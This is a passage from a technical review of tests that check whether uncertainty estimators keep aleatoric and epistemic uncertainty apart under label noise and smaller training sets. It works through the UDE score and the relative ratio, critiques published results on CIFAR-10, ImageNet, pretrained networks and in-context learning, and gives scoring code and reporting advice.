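The Uncertainty Disentanglement Error (UDE) uses Pearson correlation, which is 1 if two quantities lie on a rising straight line, −1 on a falling one, and 0 if there is no linear trend. Write r_noise(u) for the correlation between an estimate u and negative accuracy across the noise levels, and r_size(u) for the same correlation across the dataset sizes. Then

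UDE = ¼ ( |r_noise(u_a) − 1| + |r_noise(u_e)| + |r_size(u_a)| + |r_size(u_e) − 1| )

For the CIFAR-10 deep ensemble with the entropy split, the appendix of de Jong and colleagues gives these correlations:

| Experiment | Estimate | Ideal correlation | Ensemble | Departure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label noise | AU | 1 | 0.927 | 0.073 |
| Label noise | EU | 0 | 0.312 | 0.312 |
| Dataset size | AU | 0 | −0.902 | 0.902 |
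| Dataset size | EU | 1 | 0.958 | 0.042 |

The four departures add up to 1.329, so UDE, their average, is 0.332. The 2025 revision prints the formula as a plain sum, but its table contains averages, so following the formula literally gives scores four times too high.

About 70% of this total comes from the dataset-size experiment, and nearly all of that from one term. The AU estimate fell when the ensemble had less data, although it should have stayed flat. In the 2024 version, de Jong and colleagues attribute such falls to high EU crowding out AU. That can't be the whole explanation, because AU and EU don't share a fixed total with Gaussian logits, yet the ensemble's AU correlation was almost the same with them, at −0.900. Longer training is another possible cause. A network trained 10,000 times on each of 500 images may memorise them and become overconfident, which lowers its AU estimate.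 Someone who only wants to know how an estimator handles label noise should therefore look at the two noise terms separately.

#### Why the main table gives 0.415

The main table in the 2026 version gives 0.415 for an ensemble on CIFAR-10, not the recalculated 0.332. The two numbers most likely come from different training runs. The correlations in the 2026 appendix are identical to those in the 2025 revision, whose table gave this ensemble a score of 0.350, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.023. That interval includes 0.332, but 0.415 is well outside it and may come from newer runs or another network, since the 2026 version also includes ResNet18 ensembles.

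The order of averaging also affects the score, but probably not by this much. If the EU correlation is 0.3 in one run and −0.3 in another, the average correlation is 0, while the average departure from 0 is 0.3. To explain the whole gap, the ensemble's EU correlation would have to be strongly positive in some runs and negative in others, but de Jong and colleagues found very little variation between runs on CIFAR-10. It's safest to calculate UDE for each run, average the results, and publish the four correlations next to the score.

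#### How to read a UDE

The scale runs from 0 to 1.5, and a few imaginary estimators help to place a result on it.

| Estimator | UDE |
|---|---|
| Ideal correlations | 0 |
| Correct estimates with tiny random fluctuations | about 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10 deep ensemble, entropy split | 0.33 |
| Total uncertainty reported as both AU and EU | 0.50 |
| Random numbers | about 0.65 |
| AU and EU swapped | 1.00 |

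The second row is based on eleven noise levels and seven dataset sizes. Two of the four correlations come from curves that should be nearly flat, so they reflect only small random errors. Their average absolute values are about 0.26 for the noise levels and 0.34 for the dataset sizes. Averaging over more seeds shrinks the fluctuations but doesn't bring the correlations closer to zero, because correlation doesn't depend on the size of the fluctuations. For an exactly flat curve, the correlation is undefined and NumPy returns `nan`.

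The remaining departure of about 0.05 comes from curvature. If EU falls as 1/n and the error rate falls as 1/√n, where n is the amount of data, their correlation across the seven sizes is 0.98, even though both behave correctly.

### Correct estimates that lose points

Curvature also affects the AU term under label noise. For ten balanced classes, a perfect AU estimate equals the eleven label entropies in the earlier table, which level off at high shuffle rates. Accuracy on the shuffled labels falls in a straight line, so the shuffle rate can take its place in the calculation:

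1. The average entropy is 1.484 nats and the average shuffle rate is 0.5.
2. Multiply each entropy's deviation from its average by the matching deviation of the shuffle rate. The products sum to 2.467.
3. The squared deviations sum to 5.910 for the entropies and 1.1 for the shuffle rates.
4. The correlation is 2.467/√(5.910 × 1.1) ≈ 0.967.

With two classes the entropy curve bends more, and the correlation is 0.934. The penalty is small, at most 0.017 on UDE, but it means that a correlation of 0.99 isn't better than one of 0.967. An AU estimate that rises in a straight line would score 1 despite being wrong at nearly every noise level. The tester can avoid this by comparing AU with the label entropy, which is known from the shuffle rate if the original labels are reliable.

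The EU term has a more serious problem. In the earlier example of a region with 100 labels, exact Bayesian inference gives the right posterior, so no estimator could do better. Each 10% step from clean to fully shuffled labels adds five minority labels.

| Shuffle rate s | AU (nats) | EU, as MI (nats) | Rise in AU since s = 0 | Rise in EU since s = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 | 0.00414 | | |
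| 0.1 | 0.219 | 0.00477 | 330% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 0.563 | 0.00487 | 1,005% | 17% |
| 1 | 0.688 | 0.00488 | 1,251% | 18% |

EU rises by only 0.0007 nats in total, mostly in the first step. But its correlation with negative accuracy over the eleven levels is 0.60 instead of the ideal 0. That correlation adds 0.15 to UDE, even though nothing is wrong with the estimate.

The correlation also depends heavily on which levels the tester includes. With only three levels, at 0%, 50% and 100%, it is 0.87. With the ten levels from 10% to 100%, EU rises by just 2.4%, but the correlation is still 0.81 because a small, steady rise scores almost as badly as a large one.

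### The relative ratio

The score from Toure and Stephens does take the size of the change into account. At each noise level s it compares the averages with their values on clean data:

R(s) = [(u_e(s) − u_e(0)) / u_e(0)] / [(u_a(s) − u_a(0)) / u_a(0)]

The ratio is 0 if EU didn't change and 1 if EU rose by the same percentage as AU, as it would if both estimates were the same number. Toure and Stephens treat values above 0.3 as a sign of substantial contamination, and they report the ratio's absolute value. Their results are averages over five seeds.

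The 100-label example passes. The ratio is 0.177/12.51, or 0.014, at s = 1, 0.017 at s = 0.5, and 0.045 at s = 0.1, all far below the warning level.

Toure and Stephens use percentages because the scale of EU differs greatly between models. Some of their networks have low-rank weight matrices, which restrict how the sampled weights can vary. On clean CIFAR-10, a low-rank network had an MI of about 0.007 nats, compared with 0.039 for a network without this restriction. If label noise raised EU by the same percentage in both networks, the rise in nats would be much smaller for the low-rank one, and a score based on absolute changes would make its aleatoric and epistemic estimates look better separated.

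But dividing by the starting values creates a problem of its own. A model that is nearly certain on clean data starts with an AU close to zero, so any later AU is a huge percentage increase, and almost any rise in EU looks small next to it. Suppose EU rises from 0.02 to 0.40 nats when the tester shuffles half of the labels, a twentyfold increase. The verdict then depends on where AU started:

| AU at s = 0 | AU at s = 0.5 | Rise in AU | Rise in EU | Ratio |
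|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.68 | 8,300% | 1,900% | 0.23 |
| 0.31 | 1.74 | 461% | 1,900% | 4.1 |

The second row shows the earlier dataset in which 5% of the labels were wrong before any shuffling. The EU curve is the same in both rows, but the first model passes and the second fails badly.

This happens with real models too. Toure and Stephens attached Bayesian final layers to a pretrained image network and kept its other weights fixed. With an unrestricted final layer, MI rose 85%, from 0.039 nats on clean labels to 0.072 at 50% noise, yet the ratio was only 0.026. For the ratio to be that low, AU must have grown to about 33 times its starting value. With ten classes, AU can't exceed 2.30 nats, so it must have started below about 0.07.

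A low-rank final layer on the same network had a ratio of 0.737 at the same noise level. Its MI rose by 0.043 nats, from 0.0045 to 0.047, compared with a rise of 0.033 nats for the unrestricted layer. The rises were fairly similar, but one score was 28 times the other, partly because the low-rank layer started with so little EU.

The ratio also depends on the noise level chosen. The unrestricted layer's ratio was 0.325 at 10% noise, just above the warning level, and fell steadily to 0.026 at 50%. If its AU estimate was close to the label entropy at both levels, these ratios imply that MI rose to about 0.15 nats at 10% noise, four times its starting value, and then fell to 0.072 at 50%. In that case, the ratio at 50% would wrongly suggest that the model's EU barely reacted to noise, when it had reacted strongly at 10%.

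### Curves that rise and fall

Correlation can miss such a curve completely. Suppose EU starts at 0.01 nats, climbs by 0.01 at each step to 0.06 at 50% noise, and falls back at the same rate to 0.01 at 100%. Its correlation with negative accuracy is exactly zero because the two halves cancel, and zero is the ideal value under UDE. The relative ratio is also zero at 100% noise. If AU has risen from 0.05 to 1.68 nats at the peak of EU, the ratio there is still only 0.15. The model therefore passes on both scores even though its EU rose sixfold.

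A single level can have nearly the same effect. Suppose EU rises steadily from 0.010 nats on clean labels to 0.028 at 90% noise, then drops to 0.002 at 100%. Over the first ten levels the correlation is 1, the worst possible result. Adding the last level lowers it to 0.31 and improves UDE by 0.17.

These numbers are invented, but the CIFAR-10 ensemble also has an EU correlation of 0.31, and de Jong and colleagues did see EU drop at 100% noise. A correlation of 0.31 could mean that EU has a weak trend throughout, or that it rises strongly and then collapses. The collapse is not very informative, because the entropy split allows almost no EU at that level. So it makes sense to calculate every score both with and without the 100% level. For a perfect AU estimate on ten classes, leaving that level out only raises the correlation from 0.967 to 0.976.

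### What to report

A few lines of Python compute the scores. Each argument is an array with one average per level, and the arrays for the ratio start with the clean level.

```python
def corr(u, acc):
    return np.corrcoef(u, -acc)[0, 1]

def ude(au_noise, eu_noise, acc_noise, au_size, eu_size, acc_size):
    return (abs(corr(au_noise, acc_noise) - 1)
            + abs(corr(eu_noise, acc_noise))
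            + abs(corr(au_size, acc_size))
            + abs(corr(eu_size, acc_size) - 1)) / 4

def ratio(au, eu):
    return (eu[1:] / eu[0] - 1) / (au[1:] / au[0] - 1)
```

Because each score hides something, a useful report contains more than the final numbers:

- The raw AU and EU curves, in nats or bits, with the spread between seeds. If EU is much smaller than AU, give it its own axis, or a large relative change will look flat.
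- The label entropy on the same plot as AU, and accuracy on both clean and shuffled test labels.
- The slope of each estimate against label entropy, from a straight-line fit. For AU it should be near 1 if the original labels are clean. For MI it should be near 0. In the 100-label example, EU rises by about 0.001 nats for each nat of label entropy.
- UDE together with its four correlations and the levels used.
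- The relative ratio at every noise level, with its sign and the starting values of AU and EU.
- Slopes and scores without the 100% level as well as with it.

The slope shows errors in scale, which don't affect correlation. If an AU estimate is always one hundredth of the label entropy, its correlation with negative accuracy is still 0.967, but its slope is 0.01.

*JANUS* (2026), a paper on generating data under fixed constraints, is a partial model for this kind of reporting because it gives start and end values, which let a reader judge the size of each change. When the share of the Wine dataset used for training grew from 40% to 100%, EU fell 47%, from 0.167 to 0.089, with a correlation of −0.958 over four sizes. In a second experiment, 50% label noise in one region of the Iris dataset raised AU there by 190%, from 0.348 to 1.009. However, the validation table lists only the estimate that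 should change in each experiment. An estimator that returned total uncertainty as both AU and EU could produce the same table, so readers also need the AU curve for the first experiment and the EU curve for the second.

When UDE and the ratio disagree, the change in nats is usually the best guide. A rise of 0.0007 nats in EU is negligible next to a rise of 0.64 in AU, whatever its correlation. A rise in EU from 0.02 to 0.40 nats is a serious leak even if the ratio stays below 0.3, unless the model's clean accuracy has also fallen sharply.

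## What the test has found

In nearly every published run, the aleatoric estimate rises as the labels get noisier. The epistemic estimate stays roughly flat in some runs and rises almost in step with the aleatoric estimate in others, depending on the formula, the sampler, the amount of data and whether the network started from pretrained weights.

### The 2023 experiment

The synthetic dataset in the label-noise experiment by Wimmer and colleagues had two features, four classes, 6,000 training samples and 1,000 test samples. The random forest had ten trees, each up to ten levels deep, and the ensemble had ten networks, each with one hidden layer of ten units. Each tree and network trained on its own random resample of the data.

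Wimmer and colleagues expected epistemic uncertainty to rise somewhat because noise makes the boundaries between classes more complex while the learner's capacity stays the same. Aleatoric uncertainty rose for both models. Epistemic uncertainty rose slightly for the forest and stayed very low for the networks, even with 75% of the labels changed.

A rough calculation suggests that the networks' EU should have been very low. In linear regression, the average of the factor h is the number of coefficients divided by the number of training samples, and MI is about half that ratio. Each of these networks has 74 weights, so the estimated MI is about 0.006 nats at any noise level. A network isn't a linear regression, so only the order of magnitude matters. Even so, a correct EU curve would look like a line along the bottom of a plot that runs up to the maximum entropy.

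The forest is different because a tree with ten levels can have 1,024 leaves, or about six training samples per leaf, which is few enough for the tree to fit individual wrong labels. This may also be why the forest's AU stayed moderate at 75% noise, although the correct value was at least 94% of the maximum. In a separate experiment, Wimmer and colleagues found that deeper trees gave much lower AU estimates, even though performance hardly changed.

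### Four datasets and four samplers

De Jong and colleagues ran the test on CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST, the brain recordings and Wine, a set of fewer than 200 wines from three classes. On each dataset, they combined each of the four samplers with both formulas. For each of the 32 resulting combinations, they report how AU and EU correlate with negative accuracy as the shuffle rate goes from 0% to 100%. The ideal correlation is 1 for AU and 0 for EU.

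The AU correlation is at least 0.927 in 30 of the 32 combinations. Both exceptions are Flipout on CIFAR-10, where the correlation is 0.751 under Gaussian logits and 0.585 under the entropy split. Since a perfect AU estimate on ten classes has a correlation of 0.967, the differences among the other 30 mean little.

#### Gaussian logits

Under Gaussian logits, the epistemic estimate rises with the aleatoric estimate. The correlation is 0.725 for Flipout on CIFAR-10 and at least 0.93 in the other 15 combinations. De Jong and colleagues conclude that the method fails orthogonality entirely.

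That is fair for the two entropies, which most users would look at. But the sampled networks may not disagree more as the labels get noisier. In all 16 combinations, the AU and EU correlations are within 0.03 of each other, as one would expect if both entropies mostly reflect the averaged mean logits they share. In that case, as explained earlier, the EU entropy can rise while the epistemic variance falls. A tester who has saved the variances can check whether they fall.

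#### The entropy split

With the entropy split, the EU correlations vary much more:

| Sampler | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Wine | Brain recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC-Dropout | 0.266 | 0.258 | −0.873 | 0.947 |
| MC-DropConnect | 0.486 | 0.649 | 0.614 | 0.915 |
| Flipout | 0.484 | −0.604 | 0.916 | 0.926 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.312 | 0.561 | 0.700 | 0.932 |

The four CIFAR-10 correlations are compatible with a flat curve. Over eleven noise levels, a flat curve with random errors has an absolute correlation above 0.60 about one time in twenty, and all four correlations are below that. They are all positive, though, so EU may have risen slightly. A slight rise wouldn't be a fault, because exact Bayesian inference gave a correlation of 0.60 in the earlier example with 100 labels.

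These correlations are unstable because small fluctuations determine the sign when a curve is almost flat. De Jong and colleagues describe the label-noise curves for Fashion-MNIST as nearly identical to those for CIFAR-10, and the network has the same architecture. Yet Flipout's EU correlation is 0.484 on one dataset and −0.604 on the other.

On Wine, the correlations range from −0.873 to 0.916, although the samplers share the same data and basic architecture. The test set has only about 36 samples, so one extra error changes accuracy by almost three percentage points. The Wine results are therefore not a reliable basis for ranking samplers.

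The result on the brain recordings is harder to dismiss, because all four samplers give a correlation above 0.9. De Jong and colleagues suggest that noisy signals, noisy labels and small datasets make the two uncertainties hard to separate here. Another possibility is that EU should rise on this task. Each model trains on one person's recordings, so it has few labels, and shuffling makes each one less informative. The learning-theory results described earlier imply that ignorance of the original rule then starts to grow at quite low shuffle rates. The test can't distinguish a correct rise in EU from one that occurs because the EU estimate is picking up AU.

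### The drop at 100%

Epistemic uncertainty (EU) under the entropy split falls when De Jong and colleagues shuffle all the labels. They explain that the task has become meaningless and the decision boundary collapses. They had predicted that EU would stay stable except in extreme cases.

In the 100-label example, MI didn't fall when all the labels were shuffled, because the learner estimated the label probability in that region from only 100 labels. A neural network shares its weights across all inputs, so it can learn from the whole training set that no feature predicts the label. The draws then agree on nearly uniform predictions, and EU falls.

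A low EU is then correct for the label probabilities, though not for the original classes, so a drop in EU is a poor reason to fail an estimator.

### ImageNet-1k

De Jong and colleagues also trained an ensemble of three ResNeXt-50 networks from scratch on ImageNet-1k, using the reduced set of four noise levels up to 75%. They used the ensemble to compute three versions of epistemic uncertainty: mutual information, the variance between the members' probabilities, and the average divergence between pairs of members.

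| EU measure | Correlation under label noise (ideal 0) | UDE |
|---|---|---|
| MI, from the entropy split | 0.015 | 0.248 |
| Variance between members | 0.635 | 0.407 |
| Pairwise divergence | 0.687 | 0.419 |

They conclude that the entropy split estimates EU consistently and orthogonally on ImageNet-1k. This is the best EU result in the paper, and neither the drop at 100% nor the limit on total uncertainty is likely to explain it. Even at 75% noise, an AU estimate equal to the entropy of the shuffled labels would leave room for up to 1.17 nats of EU.

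But the evidence is only four points from one run. With four levels, a flat curve with random errors has an absolute correlation of 0.635 or more about 37% of the time, and one of 0.015 or less only 1.5% of the time. So the two worse results don't prove that those measures change with noise, and the value for MI is smaller than even an estimator unaffected by noise would usually get.

The variance measure may also be scoring lower because it is correct, since a correct variance estimate rises with label noise, as it did in the earlier exact calculations.

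The result for pairwise divergence is more puzzling, because this measure is approximately twice the MI when the members differ only slightly, so the two should rise and fall together. The gap between the correlations of 0.687 and 0.015 suggests either that the members disagreed strongly on many images or that both curves were nearly flat and the correlations are mostly due to chance.

The AU estimate did less well because, although it followed label noise almost perfectly (correlation 0.999), it also changed with the size of the training set (absolute correlation 0.947). One sentence in the paper's results mistakenly reverses this, describing the AU estimate as satisfying only orthogonality.

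### Are deep ensembles the best sampler?

In De Jong and colleagues' results, Flipout has the lowest (best) average UDE, 0.363 compared with 0.434 for deep ensembles. MC-Dropout has the lowest UDE on both image datasets and Flipout on the other two, while ensembles have the highest on CIFAR-10. These results don't support their claim that deep ensembles with the entropy split perform best.

Flipout isn't necessarily the better choice for someone who cares mainly about label noise, though. The table shows the correlations for the entropy split, averaged over the four datasets. Where the ideal correlation is 0, the averages are of absolute values.

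| Sampler | AU, label noise (ideal 1) | EU, label noise (ideal 0) | AU, dataset size (ideal 0) | EU, dataset size (ideal 1) | Average UDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC-Dropout | 0.954 | 0.586 | 0.850 | 0.877 | 0.460 |
| MC-DropConnect | 0.971 | 0.666 | 0.498 | 0.410 | 0.459 |
| Flipout | 0.864 | 0.733 | 0.530 | 0.941 | 0.363 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.969 | 0.626 | 0.868 | 0.964 | 0.434 |

Under label noise, Flipout is the worst of the four on both estimates. Its low UDE comes from the dataset-size experiment, especially on CIFAR-10 and Wine, where its AU estimate had correlations of only 0.13 and 0.12 with negative accuracy. On CIFAR-10, its AU estimate also responded weakly to label noise. UDE rewards an AU estimate for responding weakly to training-set size, and this offsets much of the penalty for responding weakly to label noise.

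Flipout also trained for 500 epochs instead of 100, so it had more time to memorise wrong labels. That could explain its weak AU result on CIFAR-10, but its AU correlation was 0.932 on Fashion-MNIST after equally long training.

MC-Dropout and ensembles perform about equally well on label noise alone. De Jong and colleagues still have reasons to favor ensembles, which had the best accuracy in the dataset-size experiment and the EU estimates that followed dataset size most closely. They also claim that the entropy split beats Gaussian logits in all conditions, but it does so in 15 of 16 comparisons. The exception is MC-DropConnect on the brain recordings, with a UDE of 0.811 against 0.638.

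### Pretrained networks

The results above may not apply to the many people who start from a pretrained network. De Jong and colleagues took a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet-1k and fine-tuned three copies on CIFAR-10 for 50 epochs. They compared this ensemble with the one they had trained from scratch, using the entropy split for both.

| Experiment | Estimate | Ideal correlation | From scratch | Pretrained |
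|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label noise | AU | 1 | 0.927 | 0.975 |
| Label noise | EU | 0 | 0.312 | 0.985 |
| Dataset size | AU | 0 | −0.902 | 0.904 |
| Dataset size | EU | 1 | 0.958 | 0.734 |
| UDE | | 0 | 0.332 | 0.545 |

De Jong and colleagues report the value 0.985 inconsistently. In their table, it is the correlation of EU under label noise, as reported above, but in their text it is the correlation of AU in the dataset-size experiment. UDE is the same either way. If the two values are swapped in the table, the EU correlation under label noise is 0.904, which is still very high.

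They conclude that AU and EU are almost completely conflated in the pretrained ensemble. But EU was also very small throughout, much smaller than in the models trained from scratch, as expected when all three members start from the same weights and so tend to make similar predictions. The 0.985 could therefore reflect a tiny but very regular rise in EU. The ensemble trained from scratch also differed in having ten members, a much smaller network and 100 epochs of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pretrained weights.

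Toure and Stephens reached a similar conclusion with a different design. They compared small low-rank Bayesian networks trained from scratch with the Bayesian final layers mentioned earlier, which sit on a frozen, pretrained ResNet. (They call it ResNet-18 in one place and ResNet-50 in others.) The table gives their relative ratio for MI on CIFAR-10. Ratios above 0.3 are a warning.

| Label noise | Low-rank, trained from scratch | Low-rank, frozen backbone | Full-rank, frozen backbone | MC-Dropout, frozen backbone |
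|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.040 | 1.830 | 0.325 | 0.728 |
| 20% | 0.012 | 1.344 | 0.145 | 0.519 |
| 30% | 0.009 | 0.991 | 0.077 | 0.377 |
| 40% | 0.020 | 0.832 | 0.048 | 0.282 |
| 50% | 0.020 | 0.737 | 0.026 | 0.190 |

On Fashion-MNIST, the low-rank network trained from scratch did even better, with ratios of at most 0.023. The per-class version of EU gave similar results to MI, with ratios of at most 0.047 for the networks trained from scratch and between 0.760 and 1.970 for the low-rank layer on the frozen backbone.

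Toure and Stephens argue that the training method must be the cause, because the two low-rank columns share the same dataset and type of Bayesian model. In their view, the frozen backbone supplies features that were not optimised to produce calibrated variances.

This explanation looks incomplete, because their other results show that freezing the backbone is not enough to produce a bad ratio. The full-rank layer used the same kind of frozen backbone, but its ratio was below the warning level at 20% noise and above. The same was true of the low-rank layer on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where its ratio fell from 0.373 at 10% noise to 0.052 at 50%.

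Part of the difference comes from the score. The low-rank layer started with so little EU on CIFAR-10 that any rise looks large, while its starting MI on CIFAR-100 was about nine times as high.

The score can't explain everything, because the EU of the low-rank network trained from scratch also started low, at 0.0067 nats. For its EU to have risen by as many nats as the frozen model's, its AU would have had to start below 0.01 nats and grow more than 300-fold. That is implausible for a small network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, so its EU almost certainly rose less.

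The cause could be the frozen features, but the architecture differs as well. The network trained from scratch has three convolutional layers, and the appendix mentions a Bayesian posterior only for its final part. If that description is complete, both CIFAR-10 models are Bayesian only at the end, and the relevant difference is whether the features can adapt to the noisy labels. Pretrained features may also separate the clean classes so well that the draws barely disagree until noise is added. To settle the question, someone would have to train the same architecture from scratch, with fine-tuned pretrained weights, and with frozen pretrained features, using the same Bayesian final layer each time.

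Mucsányi and colleagues found a high correlation between AU and EU across images. According to de Jong and colleagues, it was at least 0.88 for that study's CIFAR-10 model, which was trained from scratch, and at least 0.78 for its ImageNet model, which was pretrained. These results don't fit well with another suggestion by Toure and Stephens, that pretraining may account for much of the correlation.

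For now, it is safest to run the test on the kind of model that will be used, because a good result for a network trained from scratch is weak evidence about a fine-tuned one.

### Noise in a language model's prompt

In in-context learning, a model learns a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Researchers have begun to add label noise to those examples, which resembles the shuffling test but differs from it in an important way.

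In *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, a small transformer reads up to 32 examples of the rule z = ax + by (mod p) and must infer the hidden numbers a and b to answer a final query. The probability that an example's answer is random ranges from 0 to 1, but the query's correct answer always follows the rule. The experiment applies the entropy split to two samplers, a last-layer Laplace approximation and IVON, which learns a Gaussian distribution over all the weights during training.

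Both aleatoric uncertainty (AU) and epistemic uncertainty (EU) rose with the noise, although one might have expected mainly EU to rise. EU rose more under Laplace.

The way the split defines EU may explain the rise in AU. It counts only the disagreement between different draws of the weights as EU. If the examples leave a and b unclear, a single network with fixed weights will already spread its prediction over several answers. The split counts that spread as AU, even though the model is ignorant of the task and more examples would help. The paper's results on prompt length fit this explanation, since accuracy rose and AU fell as the number of examples grew.

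The rise in EU isn't clear evidence of leakage either. The transformer was trained only on clean examples, and its posterior over weights is the same at every noise level. A prompt full of wrong answers is an unfamiliar input, and different weight draws may well give different predictions for it. This makes the experiment closer to corrupting test images than to retraining on shuffled labels.

*Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* (2026) flips the labels of prompt examples for larger language models and checks whether uncertainty rises with the share of flipped labels. In one set of results, the rank correlation for its proposed AU estimate is 0.746 on AG News, a task of sorting news stories by topic, but 0.238 on a task about emotions and −0.023 on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. The entropy of the whole prediction, without separating AU from EU, has similar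 correlations on the first two tasks, 0.739 and 0.242, and a higher one on GSM8K, 0.143. The proposed estimate therefore adds little to plain entropy on these tasks. The results also don't show whether an EU estimate stays flat as more labels are flipped, which is the other half of the test.

### Finding the wrong labels

*Different Corruptions, Different Signals* (Scott, Luo and Ho, 2026) tested whether AU estimates can pick out the mislabeled samples as well as rise on average. The tests used federated learning, where several clients train a shared model without pooling their data. There were ten clients and two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (house numbers). In two to eight of the clients, Scott, Luo and Ho gave 20% to 60% of the samples a fixed wrong label.

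They then measured how often each signal ranked a mislabeled sample above a correctly labeled one from the same client. The AU and EU estimates were both at chance, averaging 0.49 to 0.50. The model's loss on the given label reached 0.85 on CIFAR-10 and 0.95 on SVHN.

An uncertainty estimate should do no better than chance at finding the mislabeled images in this test. The model computes AU and EU from the image alone, and Scott and colleagues chose the mislabeled images at random, so nothing in an image shows whether its label is wrong. A perfect AU estimate would rise equally for mislabeled and correctly labeled images. Someone who wants to clean a dataset should therefore use the loss, though it gets less reliable as the noise increases. On CIFAR-10, its score fell from 0.93 in the mildest setting to 0.70 in the most severe one.

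### The studies side by side

The table also includes *JANUS*, which added noise to one region of a dataset. Correlations are with negative accuracy unless the table gives another measure.

| Study | Label noise | Test labels | EU measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wimmer and colleagues | Random changes to 1–75% of a synthetic dataset | Not stated | MI | Slight rise for a random forest, very low throughout for networks |
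| De Jong and colleagues, four datasets | 0–100% permuted | Very probably shuffled | MI | Correlation 0.27 to 0.49 on CIFAR-10, above 0.9 on brain recordings, either sign on Fashion-MNIST and Wine |
| Same | Same | Same | Entropy from Gaussian logits | Correlation at least 0.725 |
| Same, ImageNet-1k | 0–75% permuted | Very probably shuffled | MI, variance, pairwise divergence | Correlations 0.015, 0.635 and 0.687 |
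| Same, pretrained on ImageNet-1k, fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 | Permuted | Very probably shuffled | MI | Correlation 0.985 in the table, possibly 0.904 |
| Toure and Stephens, low-rank, from scratch | 10–50% replaced at random | Clean | MI and per-class version | Relative ratio below 0.05 |
| Same, low-rank, frozen backbone | Same | Clean | MI and per-class version | Relative ratio 0.74 to 1.97 |
| *JANUS* | 50% in one region of Iris | Not stated | None given under noise | AU rose 190% |
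| *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* | Random answers in 0–100% of prompt examples | Clean query | MI | EU rose along with AU, more under Laplace |
| *Quantifying Aleatoric Uncertainty of In-Context Learning* | Flipped labels in prompt examples | Not stated | None given under noise | Rank correlation of AU with noise from −0.02 to 0.75 in one set of results |
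| Scott and colleagues | 20–60% set to a wrong class in some clients | Mislabeled and correct samples compared | MI and variance | No better than chance at finding wrong labels |

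## What a pass or a failure shows

An estimator can pass the shuffling test even if it gives every input the same two numbers. Suppose it estimates the noise rate by comparing a few hundred training labels with trusted ones, then reports the matching label entropy as the AU of every input. For EU it reports 1/n, where n is the number of training samples. When the tester shuffles more labels, the AU estimate follows the correct curve and the EU estimate stays flat. When the tester shrinks the training set, EU rises and AU stays flat. This estimator's relative ratio is exactly zero. If the undefined correlations of the flat curves count as zero, its UDE is about 0.01, compared with 0.248 for the best published result.

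A hospital couldn't use these estimates to choose which scans to send to a radiologist, because all the scans have the same values.

Real models can have the same problem in a milder form. If a tester shuffles the estimates of any passing model among the test images, the estimates no longer correspond to their images. But the averages at each noise level stay the same, so the score does too.

De Jong and colleagues call this the main limitation of their study. They measure whole datasets, and they consider a good UDE necessary, but not guaranteed to be sufficient, for separating the uncertainties of single inputs. The constant estimator shows that it isn't sufficient. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar limitation of calibration. If a conference accepts 24% of its submissions, a model that predicts 24% for every submission is calibrated, even though it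 ignores their content.

Average estimates are enough for some decisions. Someone deciding whether to pay for more training data mainly needs to know how much of the total uncertainty more data could remove. Deferral and active learning, however, depend on how uncertainty differs between inputs.

We can infer more about individual inputs from a failure than from a pass. If the average EU estimate rises, the estimate must have risen for at least some inputs. If the average stays flat, the estimate could still have risen on half of the images and fallen by the same amount on the other half.

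### Finding the cause of a failure

When estimated EU rises with label noise, the cause may be the formula, the sampling method, the training, or a real rise in EU. The easiest checks use files the tester has already saved.

| Possible cause | What to run | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | Another formula on the saved draws | EU rises under one formula but not under another that should also stay flat |
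| Memorised labels | Both estimates at earlier saved epochs | Training accuracy is well above 1 − 0.9s, and the rise in EU grows with training |
| Sampling method | Another sampler with the same network and labels | EU rises with only one of the samplers |
| Pretrained weights | The same network trained from scratch | The rise disappears |
| True EU | Training with new noisy labels in every epoch | The rise disappears, although the original model hadn't memorised its labels |

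A correct variance estimate should rise with label noise, so if variance rises while MI stays flat, that isn't evidence against the variance formula.

Changing the sampler can remove one error but introduce another. In the dataset-size experiment on brain recordings, the entropy split's AU estimate fell steeply as the dataset shrank for three of the four samplers, with correlations from −0.92 to −0.97. For MC-DropConnect, the correlation was only −0.25. De Jong and colleagues conclude that such interactions come from how a model estimates uncertainty, not from the data. But MC-DropConnect's EU estimate failed to rise as the dataset shrank, so its steadier AU estimate doesn't make it the better estimator.

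In the last row of the table, the tester deliberately does what would normally be a mistake, randomly reselecting a share s of the training samples in every epoch and permuting their labels. The labels are as noisy as before, but the network now trains on many of them for each image. If EU still rises with s, a shortage of informative labels can't be the reason, and the formula or sampler becomes the most likely cause. If the rise disappears, either the original model had memorised its labels or its true EU had gone up, and that model's training accuracy can help to tell which.

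All members of an ensemble should use the same sequence of label files. Noisy labels also make the training steps more erratic, which may leave the members further apart, so it is worth lowering the learning rate towards the end of training and checking that the result holds.

This run would be most useful for the brain recordings, where the EU estimate rose with all four samplers and true EU may have risen too.

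### Noise that depends on the input

Shuffling labels uniformly adds the same amount of noise to every image. On a balanced ten-class dataset whose original labels are certain, every image has a label entropy of 1.68 nats when half the labels are shuffled (s = 0.5). Because true AU doesn't vary between images, the constant AU estimate is correct for all of them, and the test can't expose it.

Real label noise varies with the image and the class. People mislabel a blurred photograph more often than a sharp one, and they mislabel a cat as a dog more often than as a truck. Uniform noise leaves out both patterns. Class-conditional noise, which gives each class its own error rates, includes the confusion between cats and dogs but applies the same rates to every cat image. Noise is *instance-dependent* when its probability also depends on the particular image.

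A tester can add some of this variation by shuffling labels in only one region of the input space:

1. Divide the images by a property that a network can easily see, such as brightness. Put the brighter half in one group and the darker half in the other.
2. Permute half of the labels within the bright group, separately in the training and test sets.
3. Train the model and average AU and EU for each group.
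4. Repeat the experiment with the dark group shuffled instead.

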